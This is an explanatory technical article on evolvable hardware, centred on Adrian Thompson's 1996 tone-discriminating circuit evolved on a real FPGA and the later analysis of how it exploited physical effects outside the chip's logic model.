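# Circuits evolved on real hardware that exploited physics their designers ignored

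## What is a circuit evolved on a real chip, and what does digital design ignore?

An evolved circuit is an electronic circuit that a search program produces by trial and error. The program starts from random designs, scores each one on a task, and makes new designs by combining and altering the better ones. Engineers call the field evolvable hardware. The program can score each design in a simulator, or load it onto a physical chip and measure the result. A circuit scored on a physical chip can come to depend on anything that happens in that chip, including effects that no designer wrote down.

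In the best-known case, from 1996, Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex used a commercial digital chip to evolve a circuit that told two audio tones apart. The circuit relied on electrical effects outside the chip's logic model. A few years later, Paul Layzell tried to evolve oscillators and found that some of his circuits were amplifying radio signals from nearby computers. To understand why these results surprised people, we need to know what such a chip is and what digital designers choose to ignore.

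### A circuit set by memory bits

Thompson's chip was a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose many small cells and their connections are set by bits in memory. It was an XC6216, from a family that its maker, Xilinx, later withdrew. Thompson's *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (1996) describes it in simplified form. The chip has 4,096 cells in a 64 by 64 array, each wired to its neighbours to the north, east, south and west. Input and output blocks around the edge connect the array to the chip's pins. Longer wires span 4, 16 or 64 cells, but Thompson did not use them.

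Each cell has a function unit at its centre with up to three inputs, each of which can come from any of the four neighbouring cells. The unit can compute any logical function of two inputs using multiplexers, which are electronic switches that pass one of several inputs to their output. A two-way multiplexer acts as an AND gate when signal A controls which input it passes. It passes signal B when A is 1 and A itself when A is 0, so its output is 1 only if both signals are 1.

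Each cell also has four outputs, one per side. An output can carry either the function unit's result or a signal arriving at one of the other three sides, so a cell can pass a neighbour's signal through while computing something else. Thompson's encoding uses 18 bits to configure each cell. Each of the four outputs and three inputs has a four-way switch, which takes two bits to set. The outputs therefore use eight bits and the inputs six, and the remaining four bits select the function.

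These configuration bits work differently from the instructions of an ordinary processor, though one could still call them a program. Thompson grants in *Evolving Electronic Robot Controllers that Exploit Hardware Resources* (1995) that the line between software and hardware is partly a matter of description. An ordinary processor fetches its instructions one after another while its wiring stays the same. Configuration bits hold transistor switches open or closed, which creates a particular circuit on the silicon. All the parts of that circuit act at once, at whatever speed the material allows.

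The XC6216 also suited a program that loads random designs. Its internal connections all run one way, so the program can try any configuration without joining two outputs together and damaging the chip.

### The amplifier behind the logic gate

On a diagram, a logic gate takes in 0s and 1s and puts out 0s and 1s. Physically, it is a few transistors that form an amplifier with very high gain, meaning a small change in input voltage produces a much larger change in output voltage.

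An inverter is a gate that turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. Suppose an inverter on a 5-volt supply multiplies any departure from the 2.5-volt midpoint by 20 and reverses its direction. An input of 2.4 volts, a very weak 0, then gives an output of 4.5 volts. That is 2 volts above the midpoint, so a second inverter would bring it to 40 volts below the midpoint. But the output can't go below zero, so it stops there, which engineers call saturating. The two gates have turned a weak 0 into a clean one, and this is why long chains of gates can carry 0s and 1s without noise building up.

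A gate in a normal digital circuit spends nearly all its time saturated, with its output fully high or fully low. But whenever it switches, its output passes through every voltage in between, which takes under 5 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) for a cell of the XC6216 chip.

The digital abstraction describes a circuit as gates that handle only 0 and 1. A real circuit fits this description only if the designer makes it do so. Thompson, Harvey and Husbands (1995) state the general principle in *Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences*, where they say that the designer must prevent anything a model leaves out from influencing the final behaviour. In digital design, each part of the circuit has to settle before the rest acts on its output. Feedback, in which a gate's output affects its own input, may operate only at controlled moments. Designers usually meet both requirements with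 a clock, a regular pulse sent to storage elements that take in a new value only when it ticks. Asynchronous designs have no global clock and coordinate neighbouring parts through local signals.

Treating high-gain analogue devices as perfect gates gives the designer a benefit besides reliability. Gordon and Bentley point out in *On Evolvable Hardware* (2002) that the range of possible circuits is infinite, and that this simplification reduces it to a space people are skilled at searching.

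### Three inverters in a ring

Three inverters connected in a ring, with each one's output feeding the next, show what happens without these rules. If the first output is 0, the second must be 1 and the third 0, so the first must be 1, which is a contradiction. Starting with 1 also leads to a contradiction, because the ring requires x = NOT x, which neither 0 nor 1 satisfies.

The physical ring oscillates. (It does have a balance point, with all three gates at the same middle voltage, but with high gain any noise grows on each trip round and pushes the gates away from it.) Let each inverter take a time d to respond. A change at the first output travels round the ring in 3d and comes back reversed, so the output flips. Another trip flips it back. A full cycle is two trips, or 6d. For any odd number n of inverters with delays d₁ to dₙ, and assuming that a gate takes as long to rise as to fall,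 the period is

T = 2(d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ).

Thompson and colleagues assumed gate delays between 1 and 5 nanoseconds in one of their simulations. If each inverter in the three-gate ring has a delay of 5 nanoseconds, the ring has a period of 30 nanoseconds and a frequency of about 33 MHz. If each delay is 1 nanosecond, the period is 6 nanoseconds and the frequency is 167 MHz. If the three delays are 2, 3 and 4 nanoseconds, the period is 18 nanoseconds and the frequency is about 56 MHz. The logic diagram is identical in all three cases because it omits the delays, which determine the frequency. Temperature changes the delays and therefore the frequency.

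Adding a clocked storage element to the ring removes the logical contradiction, because the rule becomes "the value after the next tick is the opposite of the value now". With a 10 MHz clock, the output flips every 100 nanoseconds and completes 5 million cycles a second, whether the inverters take 1 nanosecond or 5, provided the signal gets round the ring before the next tick. The designer gives up most of the speed but can predict the circuit's behaviour from its diagram.

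The digital abstraction ignores more than delay. In logic, "A and not A" is always 0. But when A rises, the inverter that produces "not A" lags behind, so for a nanosecond or so the AND gate receives two 1s and may emit a short pulse, called a glitch. A signal in one wire can also disturb the wire beside it (cross-talk). A storage element that samples its input while the input is changing can hover between 0 and 1 for an unpredictable time (metastability). Wires and components also have unintended electrical properties, such as stray capacitance, known as parasitic effects. Conventional digital design keeps all these effects small or gives them time to die away.

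### One turn of a genetic algorithm

The search method in this work is a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly selects candidate designs by score, then recombines and mutates them. A string of bits, called the genotype, encodes each design. A formula called the fitness function converts the candidate's measured behaviour into the score.

Thompson's first trial of the idea on circuits ran entirely in simulation. The task was to connect up to 100 gates so that one of them produced a 1 kHz square wave, with no clock and no slow components. A ring of 99 inverters, each with the longest permitted delay of 5 nanoseconds, has a period of 990 nanoseconds, so it runs at about 1 MHz, a thousand times too fast. A ring slow enough would need about 100,000 inverters.

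Thompson and colleagues began with 30 random bit-strings. For each gate, a string specified which of eight functions the gate performed and where its two inputs came from.

1. The program built each string's network in the simulator and recorded the times t₁, t₂, … tₖ at which its output switched.
2. It computed the average error E, the mean of |(tₙ − tₙ₋₁) − 0.5 ms| over successive switchings, since a 1 kHz square wave spends half a millisecond at each level. The fitness was 1/E.
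3. It discarded the five worst strings and ranked the other 25. The best received a weight of 20, the worst a weight of 1, and the rest fell on a straight line between.
4. It copied the best string unchanged into the next generation.
5. It filled the remaining 29 places with offspring, choosing parents with a probability proportional to their weight. With probability 0.7 it cut two parents at the same random point and joined the front of one to the back of the other (crossover). It then flipped each bit with probability 0.0006, or between one and two flips for a string of this length.

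Ranking matters here because the fitness scores can be very close. The best of the random networks switched at about 18 MHz. A steady square wave at that frequency has an error of very nearly the full half-millisecond and a fitness of about 2,000.1 (in units of 1/second). A network that ran at half the speed would be a real improvement, but would score about 2,000.2. If parents bred in proportion to raw fitness, that difference would have almost no effect on which networks bred. Ranking moves the slower network up the list however small the difference is.

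After 40 generations, the best network produced pulses at about 4 kHz, some 4,500 times slower than the best of the first generation. The pulses were always sharp spikes rather than the square wave that the fitness function described. Thompson and colleagues probed the network's internal signals and found that it relied on beating. For example, two trains of spikes at 10.000 and 10.004 MHz would coincide only 4,000 times a second, so a gate that responds to coincidences would produce a far lower frequency than either input. They stopped the run while fitness was still rising because simulating such networks took too much computer time.

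They then gave the gates of the final network new random delays from the same range, and its performance fell to that of a random circuit. The gates and connections had not changed, so the circuit had depended on the particular delays present while it evolved. The frequency of the inverter ring also depends on its delays, but the evolved circuit tolerated much less change in them.

### Simulated or real, with rules or without

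The oscillator experiment is an example of extrinsic evolution, in which a simulator scores the candidates and only the final design, if any, goes onto hardware. In intrinsic evolution, each candidate runs on real hardware and is scored there. Hugo de Garis, another early researcher in the field, coined both terms. Extrinsic evolution makes sense where a device tolerates only a few reconfigurations, but the search can use only what the programmer has put into the simulator. The oscillator simulation included gate delays but none of the other analogue effects present in a real chip.

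Experimenters choose separately whether the search must follow the rules of digital design. Constrained evolution keeps some or all of them, for instance by imposing a clock or forbidding uncontrolled feedback, while unconstrained evolution drops the rules on structure and timing. Thompson and colleagues note that evolving a fully clocked controller on real hardware has no benefit over evolving it in software, because the clock makes the two behave identically. A search can exploit a chip's physics only if it uses the real chip and its rules let the physics affect the outcome.

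### Thompson's case for removing the rules

According to Thompson, a human designer working without the rules of digital design would need the coupled differential equations for every piece of metal, oxide and doped silicon in the circuit, at every stage of the design. Nobody can work that way, so designers break a system into parts, restrict how the parts interact to keep the interactions understandable, and repeat this at higher and higher levels. The clock and the ban on stray feedback are part of this strategy because they make the circuit's behavior predictable.

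A search on real hardware changes some bits, measures what the whole circuit now does, and favours the change if the score improves, so it doesn't need to predict the effect. Thompson had already listed glitches, cross-talk, transients and metastability in 1995 as things that designers avoid and evolution could use. He also included properties that a designer might never know about, such as internal delays that can't be observed from outside the chip, and even the behaviour of a faulty component.

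The contrast with human engineers is a little overdrawn. Analogue designers routinely work with intermediate voltages, and Thompson himself cites Carver Mead, whose artificial retina chips exploit the natural behaviour of transistors. There is also a reasonable case for keeping the design rules in an evolutionary search, because they limit it to circuits that engineers can analyse and have grounds to trust, and make the search space far smaller. However, a structure that suits top-down design may be hard to improve through small random changes, and the larger space available without the rules may contain circuits that are easier to reach step by step.

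A search can work without the rules, which follows almost directly from how it scores its candidates. Whether it finds better circuits that way has to be tested, and the early evidence came from a robot. "Mr Chips" had two wheels, was 46 cm across, and carried one sonar pointing left and another right. Its task was to stay away from the walls of a small arena. A conventional controller would time the sonar echoes, compute a speed for each wheel and generate the motor pulses, all synchronized to a clock. Thompson instead fed the raw echo signals into a memory chip whose outputs drove the motors and also looped back to its inputs. The genetic algorithm set the contents of the memory, the frequency of the clock and, for each signal, whether it was synchronized to the clock or ran freely.

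During evolution, the robot's wheels turned in the air for convenience while a computer simulated its movements and synthesised its echoes, but the control circuit was real throughout. After 35 generations the circuit kept the robot off the walls, and Thompson reports that the behaviour carried over well to the real arena. Apart from the clock generator, the controller he analysed used 32 bits of memory and three flip-flops (one-bit storage elements).

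Thompson and colleagues also ran the search without letting it choose which signals used the clock. When every signal had to wait for the clock, all three runs failed. When no signal could use it, all three runs produced a recognisable wall-avoider, though a much inferior one. Three runs of each kind is a small sample. The results support the conclusion that this task went best when the search could decide where to use a clock, but not a general case against clocks. For his next experiment, Thompson moved to the XC6216 and gave the search no clock.

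## How was the 1996 tone discriminator evolved?

The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one. Its output had to go to 5 volts as soon as one of the tones arrived, and to 0 volts for the other. Thompson meant this as a first step towards pattern recognition and signal processing, and he suggests that such a circuit could also decode binary data sent down a telephone line as two frequencies. According to him, no one had previously evolved an FPGA configuration on a real chip.

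Thompson used a pre-release version of the XC6216 chip and let the search configure only a 10 by 10 corner of its cells. The circuit's one input and one output stayed in fixed positions, and every cell outside the corner produced a constant value. Each cell took 18 bits to configure, so the genotype was 1,800 bits long. It listed the cells from left to right along each row, starting with the bottom row.

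### Fast gates and slow tones

Both tones alternate between 0 and 5 volts and spend half their time at each. They differ only in how long each level lasts, which is 50 microseconds for the 10 kHz tone and 500 for the 1 kHz tone. (The actual frequencies were 10.416 and 1.042 kHz, which were easier to generate.) A circuit that separates them therefore needs some trace of its input from about 50 microseconds earlier.

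Each cell of the XC6216 responds in less than 5 nanoseconds, so a signal passes through a chain of all 100 cells within 0.5 microseconds, and the chain then retains nothing of it. The 10 kHz tone has a period of 100 microseconds, at least 200 times as long as the chain's delay, and the 1 kHz tone has a period at least 2,000 times as long. Thompson compares the input period with the delay of a single cell and puts the gap at five orders of magnitude. That fits the 1 kHz tone, whose period is at least 200,000 cell delays.

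An engineer would normally add a timing aid, such as a clock or a capacitor. With a 1 MHz clock, a counter would register about 100 ticks per cycle of one tone and 1,000 per cycle of the other. A capacitor charging through a suitable resistor would reach a much higher voltage in 500 microseconds than in 50. Thompson says that either aid would have made the task trivially easy, and he allowed neither. He also excluded the flip-flop in each of the chip's cells, which could have stored a bit.

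The remaining option was feedback, because a signal can keep circulating in a loop after it would have left a chain. But a simple ring of inverters oscillates far too fast, even with 99 inverters. The simulated oscillator of Thompson and colleagues gave some reason for optimism, but it only had to produce a slow signal, while this circuit had to respond differently to two slow signals. According to Thompson, many people thought the task was impossible.

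### The search procedure

The genetic algorithm worked like the one in the oscillator simulation, but it used 50 strings instead of 30 and scored each one on the chip. The best string again passed unchanged into the next generation, and offspring filled the other 49 places.

Selection was again based on rank, with the best string expected to leave twice as many offspring as the median string. If the number of offspring falls linearly with rank, the worst string leaves almost none. The crossover probability was again 0.7. Mutation flipped an average of 2.7 bits per offspring, a probability of 0.0015 per bit.

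There are 2¹⁸⁰⁰ possible 1,800-bit strings, or about 10⁵⁴², and 5,000 generations of 50 strings test at most 250,000 of them. The search could succeed only if small improvements led from useless circuits to good ones and the scores reflected those improvements.

### What the integrator measured

To test a candidate, the program first reset the chip to clear any activity from the previous circuit. It then loaded the 1,800 bits and switched the circuit on. A tone generator played ten half-second tones, five at each frequency, in a new random order for each test, so a circuit that switched its output on a fixed schedule could not score well consistently. The tones followed one another without a gap, so the circuit started each new tone in whatever state the last one had left it.

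The score came from an analogue integrator, a small circuit that adds up a voltage over time. It started from zero at the beginning of each tone, and its reading at the end was proportional to the average voltage on the output pin over that half-second. Thompson gives the fitness as

fitness = (1/10) × | k₁ Σ iₜ (over the 1 kHz tones) − k₂ Σ iₜ (over the 10 kHz tones) |.

Here iₜ is the integrator reading for tone number t, and each sum has five terms. The constants are k₁ = 1/30,730.746 and k₂ = 1/30,527.973. The vertical bars denote the absolute value, so it makes no difference which tone produces the higher output.

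The denominators of the constants k₁ and k₂ appear to be the readings that a circuit gave for each tone when it merely copied its input to its output. For precision, the equipment divided each half-second into 256 short intervals, measured each on a scale from 0 to 255, and added the results, so the largest possible reading was 65,280. A copying circuit's output is at 5 volts half the time, so its reading should be a little under half of that maximum, and both denominators are about that size. Thompson also set the constants by experiment so that such a circuit would score zero.

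On that interpretation, each product k × iₜ is the average output voltage divided by 2.5 volts, and the formula reduces to approximately

fitness ≈ | V₁ − V₁₀ | / 5,

where V₁ and V₁₀ are the average output voltages during the 1 kHz and 10 kHz tones. A circuit with a steady 5 volts for one tone and a steady 0 for the other scores about 1. A circuit that averages 3 volts for one and 2 volts for the other scores 0.2, although no digital designer would count it as working at all.

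### Two ways in which the scoring could fail

If Thompson had left the constants out by setting both to 1, the score would have rewarded a flaw in the test equipment. The integrator responded slightly differently to the two frequencies, so the copying circuit's readings for the two tones differ by about 203, or 0.7%. That difference would give the copying circuit a score of about 101. A perfect circuit would score about 30,600, but a circuit with a constant output would score zero apart from noise, so copying would still beat constant output. Thompson found that without the calibration these useless circuits were a local optimum, a design that no small change improves, and that the search could not escape from it.

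Earlier experiments had failed. Their scoring registered only whether the output was above or below the logic threshold, the voltage that separates a 0 from a 1. A threshold treats 3 volts and 5 volts as the same, so it hides any change that does not cross it. The integrator records such a change as a slightly different average, which selection can act on. The earlier scoring still imposed the digital abstraction that had been left out of the circuit, and that alone may have been enough to stop the search. Thompson concludes that finding a suitable test can be a substantial task in itself.

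### Two weeks on a desktop PC

Thompson reports that the whole experiment took two to three weeks. Testing each candidate on ten half-second tones took 5 seconds, so a generation of fifty took 250 seconds and 5,000 generations took about 14.5 days. The program also spent time calculating and saving data for later analysis, which could account for the rest. Selection, mutation and loading the chip took negligible time. The experiment ran on an ordinary PC with one extra card while Thompson worked on a different project.

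Shorter tests might have been enough. Each half-second tone contained about 520 cycles of the slower wave. Tones of a tenth of a second would still have contained about 104 and would have cut the run to three days. But the scores would have been noisier, and noise can hide the small improvements the search depends on. Thompson did not know whether the experiment would have succeeded with shorter tones.

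Running the circuits on the chip was still far faster than simulating them. A gate with a 5-nanosecond delay can switch up to a billion times in a five-second test, and a simulator would have had to compute those switches for 100 gates in each of 250,000 tests. Tracking the voltages between logic 0 and 1 would have taken even more computation.

### From a constant output to a clean switch

An oscilloscope on the output pin showed the output of the best circuit in each generation. In the first generation, that circuit produced a constant 5 volts whatever the input. Thompson attributes its score, slightly above zero, to noise. The unequal constants in the scoring formula would also have helped a little, since a steady 5 volts earns about 0.007 and a steady 0 volts earns nothing. No circuit in the initial population had any ability to do the task.

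By generation 220, the best circuit was more or less copying its input. But when the copied wave was high, a ripple blurred the trace on the screen, oscillating faster than the chip can switch between 0 and 1. When a gate's input reverses before its output has finished changing, the output turns back partway, and here that produced a small oscillation around a voltage just below the normal level for a 1. The ripple slightly lowered the average voltage, so the integrator could register it, but a test based only on the logic threshold would have missed it. A hundred generations later, the output was much the same, except that it occasionally dropped to 0 volts when it should have been high.

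The first clear progress appeared by generation 650. The output stayed high for the 1 kHz tone, with a faint trace of the input wave and an occasional low pulse, but it still copied the input for the 10 kHz tone. By generation 1100, the output was almost perfectly steady at 5 volts for the 1 kHz tone, while it still copied the 10 kHz tone and so averaged 2.5 volts. A circuit with this difference in average voltage scores about half the maximum.

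By generation 1400, the best circuit had lost this tidy half-solution, which an engineer would probably have kept while working on the other half. Its output was mostly high for the 1 kHz tone and mostly low for the 10 kHz tone, with very strange waveforms for both. This could still be an improvement because the score depended on the average output for each tone, not on how tidy the waveforms were. If the output averaged 4 volts for one tone and 1 volt for the other (numbers chosen for illustration), the score would be 0.6, against 0.5 for the earlier, tidier circuit.

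The behaviour then improved, but at generation 2550 the waveforms would still, in Thompson's words, "seem utterly absurd to a digital designer". By generation 2800, the only remaining fault was a rapid series of glitches during the 10 kHz tone. The output had also switched to low for 1 kHz and high for 10 kHz. This did not lower the score, because the formula used an absolute value. Thompson had deliberately allowed both answers, since a search finds a solution more easily when there are more of them. One or a few mutations probably inverted the output in a single step, because a gradual change would have passed through a point where both tones gave the same average and the score was zero.

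The photograph of the screen at generation 3500 shows exactly the desired output, but rare spikes that do not appear in it persisted until about generation 4100. Thompson ran the search for roughly another thousand generations, saw no further change in the best circuit, and took the best one of generation 5000 as the final result. When the tone changed, this circuit's output moved cleanly between 0 and 5 volts with no delay he could see.

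### Why these waveforms are not logic

Thompson concludes from the intermediate stages that the gates were not performing logic. The gates are high-gain amplifiers, and no rule in the search made them saturate. The search connected them in arbitrary ways and kept whatever raised the score. Thompson therefore describes the result as a dynamical system, in which voltages continuously change one another and can take any value, with no fixed time steps.

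The ripple at generation 220 is the better evidence that the circuit used intermediate voltages. Strange pulse patterns alone do not prove this, because the simulated oscillator also produced unexpected spikes, and its simulator contained only ideal gates with delays. The ripple is harder to explain that way because it stayed near one voltage and was too fast for complete transitions between 0 and 1. A description in terms of 0s and 1s would show only a constant 1 there.

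The final circuit's clean output does not show that the circuit had become digital inside. The formula gives its highest score only when the output averages 5 volts for one tone and 0 for the other, which requires the output to stay at those two extremes. Selection therefore favoured digital behaviour at the output pin but did not require it in the other cells. Thompson infers that the analogue activity probably continued inside the circuit. His later tests bear on this more directly than the oscilloscope pictures do, because they showed that some cells with no connection to the output were necessary.

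### A population of near-copies

The tone discriminator's population had already become genetically similar, forming what Thompson calls a species, before fitness began to increase. In the usual account of a genetic algorithm, by contrast, the population starts out diverse, crossover combines good pieces from different strings, and the strings become more alike as the scores rise. Once they are nearly identical, the search has more or less finished.

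He measured similarity by the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two strings differ, averaged over every pair in the population. Two random strings of 1,800 bits differ in about 900 places, so the average began near 900. The average can fall even when no circuit works well, because in each generation some strings leave several offspring and others leave none, so family lines die out by chance. In a population of 50, all the copies of a given bit will descend from a single ancestor after roughly 100 generations of chance alone, and selection on noisy scores shortens the time.

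The companion paper, Harvey and Thompson's *Through the labyrinth evolution finds a way* (1996), analyses how the population then moved through the space of possible strings. The population was highly converged but travelled a long way. Crossover has little effect in such a population, since swapping sections between two near-copies changes only the few bits where they differ. New designs have to come mainly from mutation, which makes the mutation rate important.

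Inman Harvey, Thompson's colleague at Sussex, had developed a theory, Species Adaptation Genetic Algorithms, for this kind of search. Thompson and colleagues had argued in 1995 that standard genetic algorithms are generally unsuited to evolving hardware when the number of components is not fixed in advance. For the tone discriminator, Thompson used Harvey's theory and a little experimentation to choose a rate of 2.7 mutations per string.

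The mutation rate has to be high enough to keep producing new designs, but low enough for selection to preserve good ones. At an average of 2.7 flips, only about 7% of offspring have no mutations. If every bit mattered to the circuit, the other 93% would all carry a change that could do harm. But if only a quarter of the bits mattered, about half of the offspring would have no change in those bits, and a good design could survive easily. The best rate therefore depends on how much of the genotype is junk, meaning bits that currently have no effect on the score.

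Many bits in the encoding can be junk. For example, every cell has two bits that select the source of its third input, and these don't affect the circuit's logic if the cell's function uses only two inputs. Changing them on a real chip could still have a slight electrical effect, but an effect smaller than the noise in the scoring makes no difference to selection.

Junk may also explain how a converged population could keep evolving. Each string has 1,800 neighbours that differ from it by one flip. If all of them score worse, improvement requires a lucky combination of flips, and there are about 1.6 million possible pairs. If some score the same, the population can drift to one of them, which puts 1,799 strings that were two flips away within one flip, and one of those may be better. For example, a mutation that switches a cell to a three-input function brings the setting of the third input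 into use, and that setting may have changed many times while it had no effect.

Harvey and Thompson call a set of strings connected in this way a neutral network, and suggest that such networks may have been crucial to the search. The record of one successful run can show that the population kept moving after it converged, but not that neutral changes were necessary. To show that, someone would have to repeat the search with an encoding that allowed few neutral changes and compare the results.

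## How did the circuit tell the tones apart, and why did unconnected cells matter?

The diagram of the final circuit shows many feedback paths and no division into parts with separate functions. Thompson was not surprised, since nothing in the encoding favoured such a division. But it meant he could not tell from the diagram how the circuit worked, so he began by finding out how much of the 10 by 10 array the circuit needed.

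### Tracing paths and clamping cells

Thompson first traced every route by which a signal could reach the output, through wires and function units, and removed everything else. About half of the cells and wires remained. As a precaution, he kept the paths leading to inputs that a cell's function did not use, because nobody knew exactly how function units behave inside feedback loops without a clock.

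Tracing identifies the cells that could affect the output through the wiring. To find out which cells the circuit needed, he used clamping, which fixes a cell's output at a constant 0 or 1. Each cell contains a flip-flop that the evolutionary search had not used. The PC could write a value into this flip-flop, protect it from change, and make the cell output that value instead of its normal result.

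A program picked a cell at random, clamped it to a random value and measured the fitness of the whole circuit. If the fitness had fallen, the program released the cell. Otherwise it left the cell clamped and moved on to another, so the set of clamped cells gradually grew.

The fitness tests were longer than those in the evolutionary run, but they were still too noisy to detect the small drop in fitness caused by clamping any one of some cells in the extreme top-left corner. The program therefore left each clamp on, and by the time it had clamped all these cells, the circuit was noticeably worse. Thompson chose the clamps for these cells by hand, guided by several runs of the program, and watched the oscilloscope for several minutes at a time in case a new clamp caused rare spikes.

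This left a working circuit of 32 cells. The other 68 could all stay clamped at once without affecting its behaviour. The search proceeded step by step and stopped when it could not clamp any more cells. This method does not always find the largest possible set of clamps, so slightly fewer than 32 working cells may have been enough.

Thompson suggests that the genetic algorithm may have favoured a small working part. Algorithms of this kind can drift towards designs that most mutations don't harm, and a mutation is less likely to damage a circuit that depends on fewer cells. The 32 cells account for 576 of the 1,800 configuration bits. If flips in all the other bits were harmless, about 42% of offspring would have no mutation in the bits that mattered, compared with 7% if every bit mattered.

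### The grey cells

Some of the 32 cells had no connected path to the output, so path tracing had already excluded them, yet clamping them made the circuit perform worse. Thompson shaded these cells grey in his diagram, and they are the best-known feature of the experiment.

Clamping one of the grey cells in the top-left corner had only a small effect, causing unwanted pulses in the output or a short delay before the output responded to a change of tone. But when he clamped the function unit of the grey cell at the bottom right, the circuit's performance fell severely.

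This bottom-right cell was unconnected only in the sense that none of its four neighbours took the output of its function unit as an input. Two signals that the circuit used still passed through the cell on their way to other cells. The clamp changed only the function unit's output and left those connections alone.

Even when a cell's output is not connected to anything, the transistors in its function unit draw current and sit close to other wires, so the cell can affect the circuit in ways a logic diagram does not show. Thompson inferred that the grey cells influenced the rest of the circuit by some means other than the normal connections, probably over a very short distance. He guessed that they acted through the power supply wiring, since a cell that switches can briefly disturb its neighbours' supply voltage, or through electromagnetic coupling between neighbouring wires, as in cross-talk.

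Thompson also had an early guess about how the circuit measured time, reported in *Creatures from primordial silicon* (Davidson, 1997, *New Scientist*). He thought the feedback loops probably produced altered and delayed copies of the input that interfered with the original signal in a way that separated the two tones. But he added that he didn't have "the faintest idea how it works", partly because the chip gave only digital access to its cells, so he could not measure the voltages between 0 and 1 inside it.

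The natural guesses about how the circuit told the tones apart were interfering signals, a hidden clock evolved from a ring of gates, and beating like that in the simulated oscillator. All three would require signals to keep moving around the circuit while the input stayed at one level.

### A circuit that measures single pulses

In 1999 Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell published a much fuller analysis. They argued that a working circuit's input and output mostly reflect the demands of the task, so an analyst can learn little from them about the mechanism. The analyst therefore has to look inside the circuit or test it under conditions it did not encounter during evolution.

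One unfamiliar condition was a tone between the two original frequencies. As the input frequency rose from 1 kHz towards 10 kHz, the output started low, then began to alternate rapidly between low and high. It spent more and more of its time high, until it stayed there. In Thompson's 1996 measurements, made at a temperature typical of the evolutionary run, this alternation occurred at input frequencies between about 1.6 and 4.5 kHz.

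Thompson and Layzell had noticed that the output changed only when the input fell from high to low, so they tried single pulses instead of continuous tones. If the output was low, one short high pulse switched it to high, and further short pulses left it there. One long high pulse switched it back to low. The length of the low periods made no difference, and 200 nanoseconds of low input on each side of a pulse was enough for the circuit to detect it.

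So the circuit was responding to how long its input stayed high, and it needed only one pulse. The evolutionary run had not required this, but for the two test tones, measuring the high half of the wave (50 or 500 microseconds) works as well as measuring the frequency. (The online text of the analysis gives these lengths in milliseconds, which cannot be right because the waves' full periods are 0.1 and 1 millisecond.) The frequencies of 4.5 and 1.6 kHz correspond to high pulses of about 110 and 310 microseconds, so the boundary between "short" and "long" lay somewhere in that range.

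The output reached its correct level within 200 nanoseconds of the end of the pulse. During that time it oscillated, and the oscillation either died away or ended in a change of state. At all other times the output was perfectly steady.

### How a high input stops the circuit

Because the output always ended up at one of two levels, Thompson and Layzell thought part of the circuit might make sense in digital terms. They temporarily assumed that every cell was an ordinary logic gate and drew the logic diagram, which they divided into parts A, B and C. They did not expect the diagram to capture everything, because parts A and B contained several feedback loops with no clock, which break the rules of digital design.

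However, many of the gates were canalyzing, meaning that one input can take a value that makes the other inputs irrelevant. For example, if one input of an OR gate is 1, the output is 1 whatever the other input is. Suppose we insert an OR gate into a ring of three inverters and connect its spare input to an outside signal. While the signal is 1, the OR gate outputs a constant 1, so no change can travel round the ring and the oscillation stops. When the signal falls to 0, the OR gate passes on whatever reaches it from the ring, and the oscillation starts again.

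A high input set off a cascade of canalyzing gates that broke every loop in parts A and B of the evolved circuit. Within 20 nanoseconds, all the gates in both parts had switched to fixed logic values, and they stayed there until the input fell.

Part C, built around a two-way multiplexer, produced the circuit's output. While part B was at rest, the multiplexer selected its own output, fed back after an even number of inversions and a delay of about 9 nanoseconds. Unlike the three-inverter ring, a loop with an even number of inversions returns each value unchanged, so it can hold either a 0 or a 1. Such a loop can also oscillate for a while, but it is most stable at a constant value. Part C could therefore keep the circuit's previous answer during the next pulse.

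This makes the circuit's behaviour very hard to explain. On the logic diagram, parts A and B are in exactly the same state 50 microseconds into a pulse as they are after 500 microseconds, and part C holds only the answer to an earlier pulse. A purely logical circuit would therefore do the same thing when the input falls after a short pulse as after a long one. The real circuit responded differently within 200 nanoseconds of the input falling.

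### Searching for hidden activity

Thompson and Layzell called this result astonishing and tried hard to find some activity that they had missed.

The researchers first measured the chip's power consumption. Like most chips, it was built with CMOS technology, which uses power mainly when internal voltages change. During a pulse, consumption fell back to its resting level, as one would expect if the circuit were idle.

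A power measurement covers the whole chip, so it might not reveal a single small signal. The researchers therefore connected many of the internal signals, one at a time, to an external pin. An extra connection changes the circuit, and some of these probes altered its behaviour or stopped it from working. But the researchers observed at least one signal in every feedback loop while the circuit was still telling pulse lengths apart. None of these signals showed any activity during the pulse.

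Glitches might still have been circulating in the loops but been too short to reach an external pin. To test this, they built a "glitch-catcher", basically a flip-flop, from two of the FPGA's own cells. They expected it to register any glitch strong enough to keep circulating for tens of microseconds, but it registered nothing in any of the loops.

These measurements are strong evidence because they came from the chip the circuit worked on, and each one makes up for a weakness in another. They rule out a hidden clock, glitches that circulate throughout the pulse, and beating between internal signals. They also rule out Thompson's earlier idea of interfering delayed signals as an explanation of how the circuit kept track of time during the pulse.

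Thompson and Layzell then tried to reproduce the circuit digitally in PSPICE, a standard circuit simulator. They simulated it with many combinations of time delays and parasitic capacitances, but it never told the pulses apart. The simulation did match the measurements in becoming static within a few tens of nanoseconds of the start of a pulse.

Next they built the circuit from separate multiplexer chips, because the FPGA also makes its gates out of multiplexers, and imitated the relative delays between the gates. This version did not work either, and they could not get it to produce any internal activity during a pulse. A copy's failure is weaker evidence than a measurement on the original, since the copy's delays may have been slightly wrong. Still, both failures suggest that the gates, the connections and approximate delays are not enough, and that the circuit used some property of the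 FPGA that neither copy included.

They also excluded metastability (hovering between 0 and 1), and they excluded self-heating because the length of the input's low periods did not matter. The circuit oscillates while its input is low and is idle while the input is high, so it might cool more during a longer pulse. If it relied on this cooling, one would expect the length of the low periods to matter too, since the chip would be warming up then.

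### The first ancestor that could tell the difference

Thompson and Layzell also went back through the evolutionary run, because a mechanism may be easier to see soon after it appears than after thousands of generations of refinement. They found the first circuit that responded to the input frequency at all.

During a high pulse, this ancestor's output was steadily low. After the pulse, it produced a stable, long-lasting oscillation at one of two frequencies, depending on how long the pulse had been. The circuit's immediate predecessor oscillated at the lower frequency whatever the length of the pulse.

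The mutations between the two circuits did not change the logic diagram. They altered, for example, which neighbour a cell took an input from when the cell's function did not use that input. The feedback loops were therefore unchanged, which is further evidence that circulating glitches were not responsible.

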